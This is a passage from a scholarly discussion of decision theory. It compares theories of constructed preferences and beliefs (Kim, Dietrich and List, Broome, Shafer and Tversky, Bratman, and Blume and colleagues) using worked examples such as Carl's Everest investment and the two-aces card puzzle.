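These preferences violate Local Coherence if the customer is choosing among all three policies in one decision problem. Krantz and Kunreuther don't recommend them, but they also don't accept that rationality requires maximizing expected utility. They consider maximizing expected utility an excellent tool for constructing preferences in some situations and "no more than that". They want principles of rational choice that suit constructed preferences, and say that finding them will take much more thought. Their framework can therefore describe more of people's behavior than Kim's can, but it gives less basis for criticizing that behavior.

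### One relation for every context

The economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List offer a theory that is closer to Kim's in form. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), they propose that a person's preferences depend on her motivating reasons and on a "weighing relation" that compares combinations of reasons. They apply the idea to choices in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), where people see each option as a bundle of properties. The properties that motivate them may change with the context, but a single fixed relation ranks the bundles.

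One example is William, who is choosing from a basket of fruit at a dinner party. He prefers larger fruit, but he usually also wants to be polite, which means not taking the last fruit of its kind. Offered two small apples and one big banana, he takes an apple. When the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear, the smell of chocolate makes William forget his manners, and he takes the banana.

William has reversed his preference between the apple and the banana, but one ranking of bundles can explain both choices. It puts "small and polite" above "big", and "big" above "small". Without the pear, he sees the apple as small and polite and the banana as big, so he chooses the apple. With the pear, politeness no longer motivates him, so he sees the apple only as small and chooses the banana.

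To state the theory in general, let $\mathcal P$ be the set of properties that might affect the agent's choices, and let $\mathcal P(x,K)$ be the properties in this set that option $x$ has in context $K$. Some properties belong to the option alone, such as being big. Some belong to the context alone, such as the presence of chocolate, and others depend on both, such as being polite to take. $M(K)$ is the set of properties that motivate the agent in context $K$. It must be the same in any two contexts with the same context properties, so a change in motivation always needs some difference in the context to explain it. The agent sees option $x$ as the bundle $x_K$ and chooses the options in $C(K)$:

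$$x_K=\mathcal P(x,K)\cap M(K),\qquad C(K)=\{x\in K : x_K\ge y_K\text{ for all }y\in K\}$$

Here ≥ is the fixed relation between bundles, and "$x\in K$" means that $x$ is available in context $K$. Dietrich and List say that choices have a *reason-based explanation* if some $M$ and some ≥ would produce them. They characterize such choices with three axioms:

1. If two options have the same properties in a context, the agent chooses both or neither. For all contexts $K$ and all $x,y\in K$, if $\mathcal P(x,K)=\mathcal P(y,K)$, then $x\in C(K)$ if and only if $y\in C(K)$.
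2. If two contexts offer the same bundles, the agent chooses the same bundles in both. For all contexts $K$ and $K'$, if $\{\mathcal P(x,K):x\in K\}=\{\mathcal P(x,K'):x\in K'\}$, then $\{\mathcal P(x,K):x\in C(K)\}=\{\mathcal P(x,K'):x\in C(K')\}$.
3. If a bundle is available in a context and is revealed weakly preferred to every bundle available there, the agent chooses it in that context. A bundle $S$ is revealed weakly preferred to $S'$ if, in some context, the agent chooses $S$ while $S'$ is available.

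The bundles in these axioms contain all of an option's properties in $\mathcal P$, not just those that motivate the agent. The theorem states that, for any set $\mathcal P$, choices have a reason-based explanation if and only if they satisfy Axioms 1 and 3. Axiom 2 follows from Axiom 3.

The fixed relation lets us predict William's choices from baskets nobody has offered him, if we know how he ranks bundles and that only chocolate changes what motivates him. To predict what Kim's agent will do, we would also need to know her goal. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the theory as a rebranded and somewhat more flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory, which derives an outcome's utility from its attributes. The added flexibility is in which attributes count, and the question for Kim is whether that is enough.

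### Two goals for wealth and leisure

Kim describes two goals that someone who values both wealth and leisure might have. The first is to keep weekends free for family and friends and, within that limit, build as much wealth as possible. The second is to build as much wealth as possible while having at least one meal a week with them. Suppose one job pays $90,000 but takes up every weekend, another pays $60,000 and leaves weekends free, and both allow a weekly meal. Someone with the first goal should take the $60,000 job, and someone with the second should take the $90,000 job. Kim says both goals involve the same values but trade them off differently.

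William's kind of explanation can account for this reversal too. Free weekends and a weekly meal both involve leisure, but they are different properties. In one context, free weekends and pay motivate her, so she compares "free weekends and $60,000" with "$90,000". In the other, a weekly meal and pay motivate her, so she compares "a weekly meal and $60,000" with "a weekly meal and $90,000". A single relation can rank the lower-paid job higher in the first comparison and lower in the second, because the bundles are different.

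A change in the exchange rate between the same two properties is harder to explain. In the earlier example, the choice was between a year with $60,000 and 10 free weekends and a year with $52,000 and 40. The second year is better if a free weekend is worth $300, and the first is better if it is worth $200. Suppose the person values a free weekend at $300 when her goal is to see more of her friends and at $200 when her goal is to save for a house. Kim's theory allows this, since two goals can turn the same values into different desires. But if only income and the number of free weekends motivate her both times, she is comparing the same two bundles, and a single relation would have to rank each strictly above the other, which is impossible.

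Dietrich and List prove a further theorem that covers this case, for agents motivated only by properties of the options themselves and a sufficiently varied set of contexts. Suppose two contexts offer the same combinations of such properties, and the agent's choices show that all of those properties matter to her in both. Then she must choose the same combinations in both contexts, which the person with two exchange rates does not do.

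When she thinks about her friends, she would give up no more than $300 for one more weekend, so income still matters to her. Her choice between the two years would also fit the explanation that only weekends motivate her when she thinks about her friends and only income does when she thinks about the house. But that explanation wrongly implies that, when thinking about her friends, she would give up any amount of income for one more weekend.

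Another way to keep a single relation is to count features of the context among the properties. Dietrich and List let a context include the agent's state, such as being sober or drunk, so it could presumably include the fact that she is saving for a house. "$60,000, 10 weekends and saving for a house" is then a different bundle from "$60,000 and 10 weekends", so one relation can rank the two years one way with the extra property and the opposite way without it. Dietrich and List prove that any choices with a reason-based explanation also have one in which the motivating properties never change, because the context properties can go into the bundles instead.

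This makes the relation less informative, because it now contains a separate ranking for each goal. Knowing how the person ranks the two years while saving for a house no longer lets us infer how she will rank them when she isn't. In the extreme case, $\mathcal P$ contains a property for each option in each context, such as "being this apple in this basket". Every possible pattern of choice then satisfies the axioms and has a reason-based explanation. Dietrich and List consider such explanations unilluminating and would normally exclude these properties. Goals we infer from a person's preferences would be equally uninformative.

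### Which differences between outcomes count

A theory of coherent preference therefore needs some limit on how finely people may distinguish outcomes, and John Broome proposes one based on goodness. According to Kim, Broome holds that it is rational to prefer one alternative to another only if they differ in some good or bad respect. Broome calls this a rational requirement of indifference. If eating steak on a Tuesday is neither better nor worse than eating it on a Wednesday, a person must be indifferent between them, and she can't use the day to justify reversing her preferences.

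Broome's requirement stops people from treating outcomes as different when nothing good or bad distinguishes them, whereas under Kim's constraint a goal lets people treat outcomes as the same even when something does. Arriving on time with both shoes is surely better than arriving on time with one, but someone whose only goal is punctuality may count them as the same outcome. If she also wanted to make a good impression, she would have to distinguish them. Kim's constraint also depends on her own values, and Kim imposes no outside standard of goodness on them.

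Kim mentions two more differences. He wants to explain how people should form their desires about outcomes as well as how they should tell outcomes apart, and he thinks one goal can do both. He also makes a weaker claim than Broome's about why a limit is necessary, which is only that a theory of rationality can't apply to people with limited minds unless it restricts which consequences matter. Broome argues that rationality can't constrain practical preferences at all without principles for individuating outcomes. Kim thinks this assumes that people can always make their preferences coherent by describing their options more finely. He doubts that they can, because if the finer descriptions really refine the original options, the preferences between them should match the original preferences, so any cycle among the originals will remain.

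This is an advantage for a theory of human deliberation, but it leaves Kim without Broome's protection against arbitrary distinctions. Someone could value eating steak on Wednesdays for its own sake, and goal-relative rationality would not rule this out.

### What stays the same between decisions

The three theories that let preferences depend on goals or motivating properties differ in what they hold fixed:

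| Theory | What may change from one decision to the next | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Krantz and Kunreuther | The goals, their importance and the rule for combining them | Nothing that the theory requires |
| Dietrich and List | The properties that motivate the agent | The relation that ranks bundles of properties |
| Kim | The goal, and with it the relevant values and their trade-offs | The values, as preferences that hold when all else is equal |

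Kim holds fixed much less than a complete ranking of bundles, but enough to limit how far preferences can change. As long as the runner's values stay the same, no goal based only on success and health can make her prefer not finishing to finishing when both outcomes involve temporary pain. A change of goal can reverse her preference only in the three pairs where success and health conflict.

The same limit applies to the man who prefers seafood on holiday and steak at lunch. If he values both light meals and filling ones, each dish may satisfy a different value. He could then favor lightness on holiday and a filling meal at lunch, and both preferences would be rational*. But Kim stipulates that the two options are otherwise identical. If taste is the only difference that matters to the man, and he values the taste of seafood more, a goal might lead him to ignore taste and be indifferent,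 but he could prefer steak only if his values had changed between the two decisions. Kim describes stable values as a fact about most people, not a requirement of rationality, so Kim would need a further argument to say that the man had done anything wrong.

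## Building beliefs for one deliberation

A goal settles which consequences a person has to consider, but to calculate an expected utility she also needs a set of states and a probability for each. Suppose someone wants to get home as fast as possible and can take the freeway or the back streets. Heavy traffic would make the freeway slow, so she has to consider whether there is any. Kim calls a state *consequence-determining* if some act open to her leads to one relevant consequence when the state holds and a different one when it doesn't. Her goal limits how many of these states there are. Fog that only hides the view of the hills doesn't affect how soon she gets home, so she would have to consider it only if she also cared about the view.

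A state can also matter because it bears on the probability of a consequence-determining state. Heavy traffic is more likely if there is a big game in the city tonight. Kim calls the game *evidentially relevant*, meaning that considering it would change the probability she gives to heavy traffic.

Her goal doesn't limit the evidentially relevant states. Rain might stop the game, the forecast of rain might come from an unreliable station, and a team on a winning run would draw a bigger crowd. She doesn't care about any of this for its own sake, but it all bears on something she does care about. As with the correlations that upset Carl's simple model, she can keep raising these questions for as long as she can think of more.

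Kim uses an *evidential assumption*, which matches what a person knows to a chance process with known probabilities. In his simplest example, he sits in a park, sees John walking, and wonders whether John will step onto the road with his right or left foot. He knows nothing that would give John a reason to prefer either foot, so he treats the step as random and gives each foot a probability of 0.5. He then doesn't need to ask about John's shoes or which hand John writes with. The assumption limits what he has to consider and supplies the numbers, much as a goal does for desires.

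### Comparing evidence with a game of chance

This approach to probability comes from Shafer's comparison between a person's decision and a gambler's. The gambler knows the chances, while anyone else has to argue that their evidence is like knowing them. *Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment* (Shafer and Tversky, 1985) describes how someone might make that argument.

They compare weighing evidence to running an experiment, whose quality depends on its design. To estimate how many eggs the United States produces each day, one could guess the number of chickens and how many eggs each lays. One could also guess the number of people and how many eggs each eats, and add something for waste and exports. Most people would do better with the second method because they know more about eating eggs than about keeping chickens.

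On this account, a probability of 0.7 means that the evidence supports a conclusion about as strongly as knowing that a chance device produces that result 70% of the time. A person can make this comparison without believing that such a device is at work. She can ask how often things have turned out this way in similar situations, build a causal model and ask what it tends to produce, or ask what odds she would accept in a bet. Shafer and Tversky find bets the least helpful, because thinking about a bet distracts the person with questions like how much her opponent knows. They also point out that a gambler usually bets on a team because he thinks it will win, and doesn't learn what he thinks by looking at his bets, though they accept that Savage and others showed how to derive probabilities from preferences between bets.

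Their main example is a 1,650-yard swimming race. After 1,000 yards, Curt is half a lap ahead of his nearest rival, Cowan, and is swimming much faster than ever before. A spectator who has followed Curt for several seasons gives a probability of 0.8 that he will keep up the pace, 0.15 that he will slow down soon and 0.05 that he will collapse near the end. She thinks his chances of winning in these cases are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.7. Her overall probability that he wins is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.87.

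In a second design, the spectator considers Cowan more closely. She knows only his name, so she treats him as a random swimmer from the league. She estimates that 10% of the league's swimmers could speed up at this stage, 70% could only hold their pace and 20% would have to slow down. She also assumes that Cowan's reserves are independent of Curt's tactics. She then estimates Curt's chances for each combination of what the two men might do, which gives him an overall chance of 0.88.

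The agreement is reassuring, but both answers draw on one person's impressions, and Shafer and Tversky admit that some numbers in the second design seem to be "pure speculation". They also analyze the race with *belief functions*, a rival method that lets a person leave some of her belief uncommitted. Using the second design's judgments about the two swimmers, but not its speculative numbers, they get a degree of belief of 0.792 that Curt will win and 0.056 that Cowan will. The remaining 0.152 goes to neither, because those judgments don't determine who would win in the other cases. Kim's agent always ends up with ordinary probabilities, whereas Shafer and Tversky think no single method need be right for every person and problem.

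Shafer once planned to extend this approach to choice. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), he recalls writing a 1982 working paper called "Constructive decision theory", a title Blume, Easley and Halpern later used. He argued there that the goals people adopt, like their beliefs, have only limited detail, so people can compare actions without worrying about "the price of beans in China".

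### The puzzle of the two aces

A person may need an evidential assumption even in a real game of chance. Kim illustrates this with a deck of four cards, the ace and deuce of hearts and the ace and deuce of spades. John receives two cards at random, so there are six equally likely hands and the probability that he has both aces is 1/6. You ask whether he has an ace, and he truthfully says yes. This rules out the pair of deuces, which leaves five hands and raises the probability to 1/5.

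John then tells you that he has the ace of hearts. The probability that he has both aces now depends on why he said it, and need not be 1/3 even though only three hands contain that card. The table gives the chance that an honest John would say "I have the ace of hearts" with each hand, under three rules he might be following.

| John's hand | He answers "Have you the ace of hearts?" | He names the suit of an ace he holds | He names one of his two cards |
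|---|---|---|---|
| Both aces | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ace of hearts, deuce of hearts | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ace of hearts, deuce of spades | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ace of spades with either deuce | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability of both aces afterwards** | **1/3** | **1/5** | **1/3** |

Whenever the rule leaves John a choice, he chooses at random. If he is naming the suit of an ace, he has a choice only when he holds both, and then he says "hearts" half the time. Bayes's theorem gives

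$$P(\text{both aces}\mid\text{says hearts})=\frac{\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac15\cdot1+\tfrac15\cdot1}=\frac15$$

His statement rules out two of the five hands, but he is also only half as likely to make it if he has both aces as if he has the ace of hearts and a deuce. These effects cancel out, so you have learned nothing about whether he has the other ace.

Kim also arrives at 1/5 when John volunteers the information, but the printed calculation is wrong. It uses a 1/2 chance that John claims the ace of hearts for each of the five hands, including the two that don't contain it. The total happens to be the same, so the error doesn't affect the result. Kim also describes John as answering a question about "one of the cards" in his hand, which fits the last column of the table better and would give 1/3.

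You could model John's rule as a further uncertainty. If you thought he was equally likely to be answering the direct question or naming the suit of an ace, the probability of both aces would be 3/11, or about 0.27. But you would need a reason for thinking the two rules equally likely, and you might then wonder whether John always tells the truth. Kim thinks this explains why it can be reasonable to set aside information one has, since a person may hear what John says and have no idea how to turn it into a probability.

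Shafer finds the same gap in the standard rule for updating, which replaces the probability of A with the probability of A given B once a person learns B. He argues that this is justified only if how she learned B is independent of the uncertainties about A. This condition fails if John's choice of what to say depends on whether he has a second ace. Probability theory can express the independence, but someone has to judge whether it holds, because, as Shafer writes, "The machinery does not tell us whether to make the judgement."

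### Carl's finished model

With a goal and an evidential assumption, Carl can build a model that holds up under further questions. Kim has him adopt the goal of having a real adventure, which he decides must involve an exotic place and a dangerous activity. Everest offers both, the Maldives offers only the exotic place, and home offers neither. Carl also knows that the investment will work if the price of oil doubles and fail if it doesn't. He is fairly sure that the price will rise but can't tell whether it will double, so he assumes it is as likely to double as not.

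| | Oil price doubles (0.5) | Oil price doesn't double (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Invest the money | Exotic and dangerous | Neither |
| Go to the Maldives | Exotic, not dangerous | Exotic, not dangerous |

Kim doesn't say what Carl should do, and the answer depends on how much the danger matters to him. Let Everest be worth 1 and home 0, so investing is worth 0.5. If Carl gives danger and exotic places equal weight, the Maldives is also worth 0.5 and the two acts tie. If danger gets 0.6 of the weight, the Maldives is worth 0.4 and he should invest.

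The questions that earlier changed Carl's mind no longer do so. A climber who turns back below the summit has still been somewhere exotic and done something dangerous, so Carl loses nothing by the standard of this goal if he fails to reach the top. The stock market and the price of natural gas make no difference, since he treats the price of oil as a coin toss. Everest is worth the same to him whether or not oil doubles, which avoids Jones's problem with his convertible. According to Kim, no finer description of the states or consequences is relevant, so the model is stable.

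This is true only because Kim also supposes, "for simplicity", that nothing except the investment affects which consequence occurs. But the authorities might close Everest to climbers after Carl has made his money, leaving him with no adventure. By Kim's definition, the closure is consequence-determining. If Carl put its probability at a quarter, investing would be worth 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and he should go to the Maldives. The model must therefore also assume that the expedition will go ahead, which neither Carl's goal nor the coin toss establishes.

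### Stability by assumption

Carl's model seems to be stable only because he has decided to let nothing change it. Kim openly says that in such cases we have "simply assumed that there are no unaccounted for correlations". But if an assumption is enough, Carl could have made his first table stable by assuming that the investment had a 0.6 chance of working and that no further fact about Everest mattered. A Comprehensive Bayesian could also take any convenient model and assume that the rest of the world was irrelevant. Kim rejected small models because new questions would change the agent's judgments, but his own solution appears to require the agent to stop asking such questions.

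The objection is weaker against goals than against evidence. What Carl wants from this choice is largely up to him. If he wants only adventure, frostbite is irrelevant to whether he gets it, although he may regret choosing such a narrow goal. But he does not control whether the price of oil doubles, and nothing he decides can make natural gas irrelevant to it.

Kim's best example of a stable belief is about an actual coin. Its two faces are much alike, and if it spins enough times, small imperfections hardly matter. Any further detail about the toss then bears equally on heads and tails, so their probabilities stay equal. This stability depends on what we know about coins. Carl knows nothing comparable about oil, because the price doubling and the price not doubling have no such symmetry. If he divided the possibilities into a doubling, a smaller rise and no rise, and treated those as equally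 likely, the investment would have a one in three chance of working. It would then be worth 0.33, less than the Maldives at 0.4.

The best reply is to treat Carl's model as an argument, as Shafer does. In *Weighing Evidence* (1983), Shafer and Tversky reject the idea that people have well-structured probabilities hidden in their minds, ready to be elicited. People build their probabilities, and others can evaluate "the cogency of the whole process". On this view, an evidential assumption is a premise that Carl has to defend. Kim agrees that evidence must support a probability judgment, and that one can always ask whether someone has chosen the right comparison. A critic could look up how often the price of oil has doubled over a similar length of time. If it has happened in one such period out of twenty, the coin is a poor comparison, and Carl should drop it. Shafer and Tversky warn that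 a vivid causal story can hide such doubts, and that the record of similar cases is sometimes a better guide.

Carl can also check how much his choice depends on the premise. If the Maldives is worth 0.4, investing is better whenever the probability of a doubling is above 0.4, so he doesn't need it to be exactly 0.5. He could defend the weaker assumption that the probability is close to 0.5 or higher, and then ignore any news too minor to bring it below 0.4. His probabilities may then move a little, so he gives up strong stability, but he has a better reason to trust his choice.

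This reply makes it reasonable for Carl to use a small model, but it also means that stability shows less. Carl would still change his mind if he read a convincing forecast that oil prices were about to fall, and he would be right to. He has a useful reason to stop asking questions, but he doesn't know that the answers would make no difference.

### Taking something as given

When Carl plans as if the expedition will go ahead, he relies on something he may not be sure of. Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), calls this *acceptance* and distinguishes it from belief. On his account, a person's beliefs at a given time respond to evidence, can't be adopted at will, and don't vary with the decision she is making. What she accepts can vary between decisions, for practical reasons. A woman planning to build a house might take it as given that every bill will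 come in at the top of the builder's estimate, because running out of money would be a disaster. If a friend offered her a bet on the final cost, she would reason from what she actually expected.

The philosopher L. J. Cohen also treats acceptance as voluntary and dependent on context. Kim reports that Cohen compares accepting a claim to mentally saying "yes" to it, and thinks that someone who accepts a claim may use it in later reasoning.

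Kim divides this attitude into accepting and premising. *Accepting* a claim means settling on it as the answer at the end of an inquiry. *Premising* it means taking it as given while deliberating. The agent chooses whether to accept a claim by weighing the value of an informative answer against the risk of error. For example, if a correct answer is worth 1 to her, a wrong answer is worth −4 and leaving the question open is worth 0, she should accept an answer only if its probability is above 0.8.

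For premising, Kim proposes a different test. An agent may take a claim as given if she thinks it more likely than not and if doing so would leave her preferences unchanged. He illustrates the test with bets on a coin, assuming that only the expected winnings matter. Bet A pays $10 whatever happens, and bet B varies:

| Probability of heads | Bet B pays on heads | Bet B pays on tails | Expected value of B | Better bet | Better bet if heads is given | May she premise heads? |
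|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $0 | $200 | $20 | B | A | No |
| 0.9 | $0 | $10 | $1 | A | A | Yes |
| 0.75 | $8 | $20 | $11 | B | A | No |
| 0.9 | $8 | $20 | $9.20 | A | A | Yes |

So whether she may take heads as given depends on both the stakes and how likely heads is. Kim requires the claim to be more likely than not. Without this requirement, an agent could take anything as given when one act is better in every state, because no premise could change her preference.

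The test must cover only the acts she can choose. Savage's theory also includes imaginary acts, some of which differ only in what happens if the coin lands tails. Once she takes heads as given, she becomes indifferent between them. If the test counted her preferences between such acts, she could never take as a premise anything she was less than certain of.

She also has to repeat the test after adding each premise. Suppose one of Ann, Bob and Cal will win a prize, each has the same chance, and her choice doesn't depend on who wins. "Ann won't win", "Bob won't win" and "Cal won't win" each have a probability of 2/3 and pass the test separately, but they can't all be true. If she adds the premise that Ann won't win and updates, the probability that Bob won't win falls to 1/2, so she can't also add the premise that Bob won't win.

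An agent can be entitled to premise a claim she shouldn't accept, or to accept one she shouldn't premise. If a claim has a probability of 0.51 and her choice doesn't depend on it, she may premise it even if it would be rash to accept it as the answer to a serious inquiry. Now suppose she is 99% sure of a claim and must choose between two bets. The first pays $1,000 if the claim is true and costs her a large sum if it is false. The second pays $100 if the claim is true and $1 if it is false. She prefers the first bet if she premises the claim, but that bet has the lower expected value if the possible loss is more than $89,099. Kim concludes that no claim is so likely that she may premise it whatever the stakes.

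Kim's test is stricter than Bratman's account in one way. If the woman building a house thinks the bills will probably come in below the top of the estimate, she can't take it as a premise that they will reach it, however prudent that would be. Kim could say that the woman should include the lower bills in her model and assign a low utility to running out of money. That would be more accurate, but it would take more work, which is part of the reason people rely on such premises.

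Kim's test also can't justify an evidential assumption. To apply it, Carl would need a probability for the claim that oil behaves like a coin, and he doesn't have one, because his probabilities are supposed to come from that assumption.

### When certainty has to be withdrawn

An agent who takes a claim as given is certain of it for the rest of that deliberation. Philosophers often object that if belief were certainty, a believer should bet her life on a belief to win a penny. Kim avoids this because an agent may take a claim as given only when certainty and her actual degree of belief would lead to the same preferences.

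Roger Clarke argues in *Belief Is Credence One (in Context)* (2013) that to believe something is to give it a probability of 1, relative to the possibilities one takes seriously at the time. A man may be certain that his car is outside while he plans his evening. If someone asks him to stake his house on it, he starts to take theft seriously and is no longer certain.

This describes some of Carl's attitudes better than Kim's test does. Carl's model contains no state in which Everest closes, so in his model the expedition goes ahead with probability 1. He left the possibility of closure out, perhaps without noticing, rather than starting with a lower probability and checking that rounding it up would be harmless. Leaving it out can change which act is best.

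Such certainty is hard to withdraw by ordinary updating. If $P(H)=1$, then for any evidence $E$ with a positive probability,

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H\text{ and }E)}{P(E)}=1$$

Nothing Carl learns within the model can make him doubt the expedition. To doubt it, he has to change the model, and the rule for updating doesn't cover how to do that. Kim accepts this limit and says the rule applies only while the set of possibilities and the original probabilities stay fixed.

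When a premise has passed Kim's test, the agent can simply return to the probability she had before she adopted it, such as 0.9 for heads. But if she had left a possibility out, she has no earlier probability to return to. She might make room for it by reducing her other probabilities in proportion. If Carl realizes that the investment fund could freeze his money, and gives this a probability of 0.1, he would give 0.45 to each of his two original states. But he can't get the 0.1 from this rule, and it would be wrong to keep the two states equally probable if funds are more likely to freeze when oil prices jump.

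Some of what a person accepts in one deliberation should also carry over to the next. Kim imagines someone who investigates whether New York is larger than Seattle, accepts that it is, and then must choose between a bet that pays if New York is larger and one that pays if it isn't. She should obviously take the first, but Kim admits that his theory doesn't require her to, because what she accepts in one deliberation has no fixed effect on what she may use as a premise in another. He suggests that she may have learned only the answer to a question framed in a particular way. This is a fair point if she was comparing populations and the bet is about area, but it doesn't help if the bet is about the same question she investigated.

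It is harder to justify having different beliefs in different deliberations than having different desires. Suppose that on the same afternoon Carl gives a doubling of the oil price a probability of 0.5 when he thinks about Everest and 0.1 when he thinks about buying a car. He may value the outcomes differently because he wants different things from a holiday and a car. But both decisions depend on the same oil price, and he has learned nothing new about it. He might reasonably use a rough estimate for one decision and a careful estimate for the other. If he has already made the careful estimate, though, he needs some reason besides a different goal for not using it in both.

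## States and outcomes built from descriptions of choices

Carl had to build a model before he could say which act he preferred. In Blume and colleagues' theory, by contrast, a person already has preferences between plans described in words, and a theorist constructs everything else from them, including the probabilities and utilities. The theory first appeared in a conference paper in 2006, and the journal version followed in 2021.

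"Constructive Decision Theory" points out that it is usually the analyst who translates everyday descriptions of options into states and outcomes. An experiment on expected utility therefore tests both whether people maximize expected utility and whether they understand the problem as the experimenter does. A 2016 result by Grabiszewski, which the paper cites, makes the translation look even more important. If someone's preferences in a finite model are complete and transitive and satisfy a monotonicity condition, another model exists in which the same preferences maximize expected utility. So whether a person counts as an expected utility maximizer depends heavily on what the states and outcomes mean.

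### Choices as small programs

The theory begins with a finite list of *primitive tests* and a finite list of *primitive choices*. Primitive tests are statements that are true or false, such as "the economy will be strong next year", and people can combine them with "and" and "not". Primitive choices are options that the theory doesn't break down, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM". If *t* is a test and *a* and *b* are choices, then "if *t* then *a* else *b*" is also a choice. Since *a* and *b* can contain conditions, choices are like programs in a very simple programming language. A second version of the language also allows lotteries between choices.

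Each person also has a *theory of the world*, a set of tests that she takes to be true whatever happens. Her theory might include the statement that the sun will rise tomorrow, though a more cautious person would leave it out.

Suppose Carl's two primitive choices are to invest his inheritance and to go to the Maldives. Before he acts, he will find out whether Everest is open to climbers and whether his financial adviser recommends the investment. An *atom* is a full set of answers to the primitive tests, so two tests give four atoms. Each of Carl's programs tells him which primitive choice to make in each atom:

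| Program | Recommended, open | Recommended, closed | Not recommended, open | Not recommended, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | Invest | Invest | Invest | Invest |
| Go to the Maldives | Maldives | Maldives | Maldives | Maldives |
| If Everest is open then invest, else go to the Maldives | Invest | Maldives | Invest | Maldives |
| If Everest is open then (if recommended then invest, else go to the Maldives), else go to the Maldives | Invest | Maldives | Maldives | Maldives |

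Carl can write infinitely many programs, but they produce only 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 different rows. If his theory of the world includes the statement that the adviser never recommends the investment while Everest is closed, the second column disappears, leaving three atoms and eight possible rows.

### The cancellation axiom

Savage's independence condition refers to states, so Blume and colleagues can't use it before they have constructed any. They use a *cancellation* axiom instead. It applies to two lists of programs, $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $b_1,\dots,b_n$, that lead to the same primitive choices, each the same number of times, in every atom consistent with the person's theory of the world. The lists are then equally good overall, so if the person likes each $a_i$ from $a_1$ to $a_{n-1}$ at least as much as the corresponding $b_i$, she must like $b_n$ at least as much as $a_n$.

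For example, suppose the only test is whether Everest is open. The first list contains "go to the Maldives" and "invest". The second contains "if Everest is open then go to the Maldives, else invest" and "if Everest is open then invest, else go to the Maldives". Whether or not Everest is open, each list leads to one investment and one trip to the Maldives. Suppose Carl likes "go to the Maldives" at least as much as "if Everest is open then go to the Maldives, else invest". These programs differ only if Everest is closed, so he seems to like the Maldives at least as much as investing in that case. Cancellation then requires him to like "if Everest is open then invest, else go to the Maldives" at least as much as "invest".

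In this example, cancellation has the same effect as independence. Cancellation also implies transitivity, and it is stronger than independence and transitivity together. Blume and colleagues show this with a ranking of nine acts that have three possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are first, second and third prize, and the result of a football match determines which one a person gets. She prefers first prize for a home win and second prize for a home loss to the reverse. She also prefers second prize for a home win and third prize for a home loss to the reverse. But she prefers third prize for a home win and first prize for a home loss to the reverse. Her full ranking can satisfy transitivity and independence, but it violates cancellation, and no expected utility maximizer could have it.

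The axiom may seem demanding for people who overlook simple logical connections. Blume and colleagues reply that anyone who maximizes expected utility given her own view of the world will satisfy it, even if she has never heard of it. This is true, but it is a weaker defense than Savage's claim that he wanted to correct his preferences when they violated his axioms. Few people would notice a violation that appeared only when they compared two lists of six programs.

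### What the theorem constructs

Blume and colleagues prove that a person's preferences over a set of programs satisfy cancellation if and only if a theorist can represent them in the following way. (For incomplete preferences, they use a slightly stronger form of the axiom.) There is a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of outcomes. Each test corresponds to a set of states, in a way that respects the person's theory of the world, and each program $a$ corresponds to a function that gives an outcome $a(s)$ in each state. There is also a set $\mathcal V$ of pairs, each containing a probability function $p$ and a utility function $u$, such that

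$$a\succeq b\quad\text{if and only if}\quad\sum_{s\in S}p(s)\,u(a(s))\ge\sum_{s\in S}p(s)\,u(b(s))\ \text{ for every }(p,u)\in\mathcal V$$

where $a\succeq b$ means that she likes $a$ at least as much as $b$. If her preferences are complete, one pair is enough and the states can simply be the atoms.

The proof for complete preferences has two steps. The first finds a score for each primitive choice in each atom, so that adding up a program's scores gives its place in the ranking. Suppose these scores fit Carl's preferences:

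| | Recommended, open | Recommended, closed | Not recommended, open | Not recommended, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Maldives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Always investing scores 3.5 and always going to the Maldives scores 4. Investing whenever Everest is open scores 5.5. The most cautious program in the earlier table, which invests only if Everest is open and the adviser recommends it, scores 6.

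The second step turns scores into probabilities and utilities. Blume and colleagues define an outcome as a pair made up of an atom and a primitive choice, such as "going to the Maldives while Everest is open". They then assign any nonzero probabilities to the atoms and divide each score by the probability of its atom to get a utility. If each of Carl's four atoms has a probability of 0.25, the Maldives has a utility of 4 in all of them. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, the Maldives has a utility of 10 when Everest is open and 2.5 when it is closed. Each program has the same expected utility under both assignments, although Everest has a 0.5 chance of being open in the first and a 0.2 chance in the second.

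Carl's preferences therefore don't reveal how likely he thinks it is that Everest will be open. Requiring the Maldives to have the same value in every state doesn't settle the matter, because probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 would also fit, with that value set at 5 and investing worth 10, 0, 2.5 and 0. The utilities depend only on outcomes, as expected utility theory requires, but this is because each outcome already includes the state. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that explaining these choices by beliefs and desires makes sense only if the outcomes have "some justification external to our theory".

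Money can sometimes provide this justification. Another theorem fixes the outcomes in advance and allows lotteries. It assumes that there is a best and a worst outcome, that the person can rank all the outcomes and lotteries over them, and that learning the result of a test doesn't change this ranking. Utility then depends on the money alone. Suppose the best outcome is $50,000 and the worst is nothing, and Carl is indifferent between getting $50,000 if Everest is open and a lottery with a 0.3 chance of $50,000, where both otherwise pay nothing. His probability that Everest is open must then be 0.3.

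Fixing the outcomes can require more states than the person can describe. Blume and colleagues imagine someone who prefers $50,000 to 100 shares of Alphabet, and the shares to nothing. Her language contains no tests, so there is only one atom. But if the only outcomes are $50,000 and nothing, a single state would make the shares equivalent to one or the other. The theorist therefore needs at least two states, one where the shares are a good investment and one where they are a bad one, even though she can't describe the difference.

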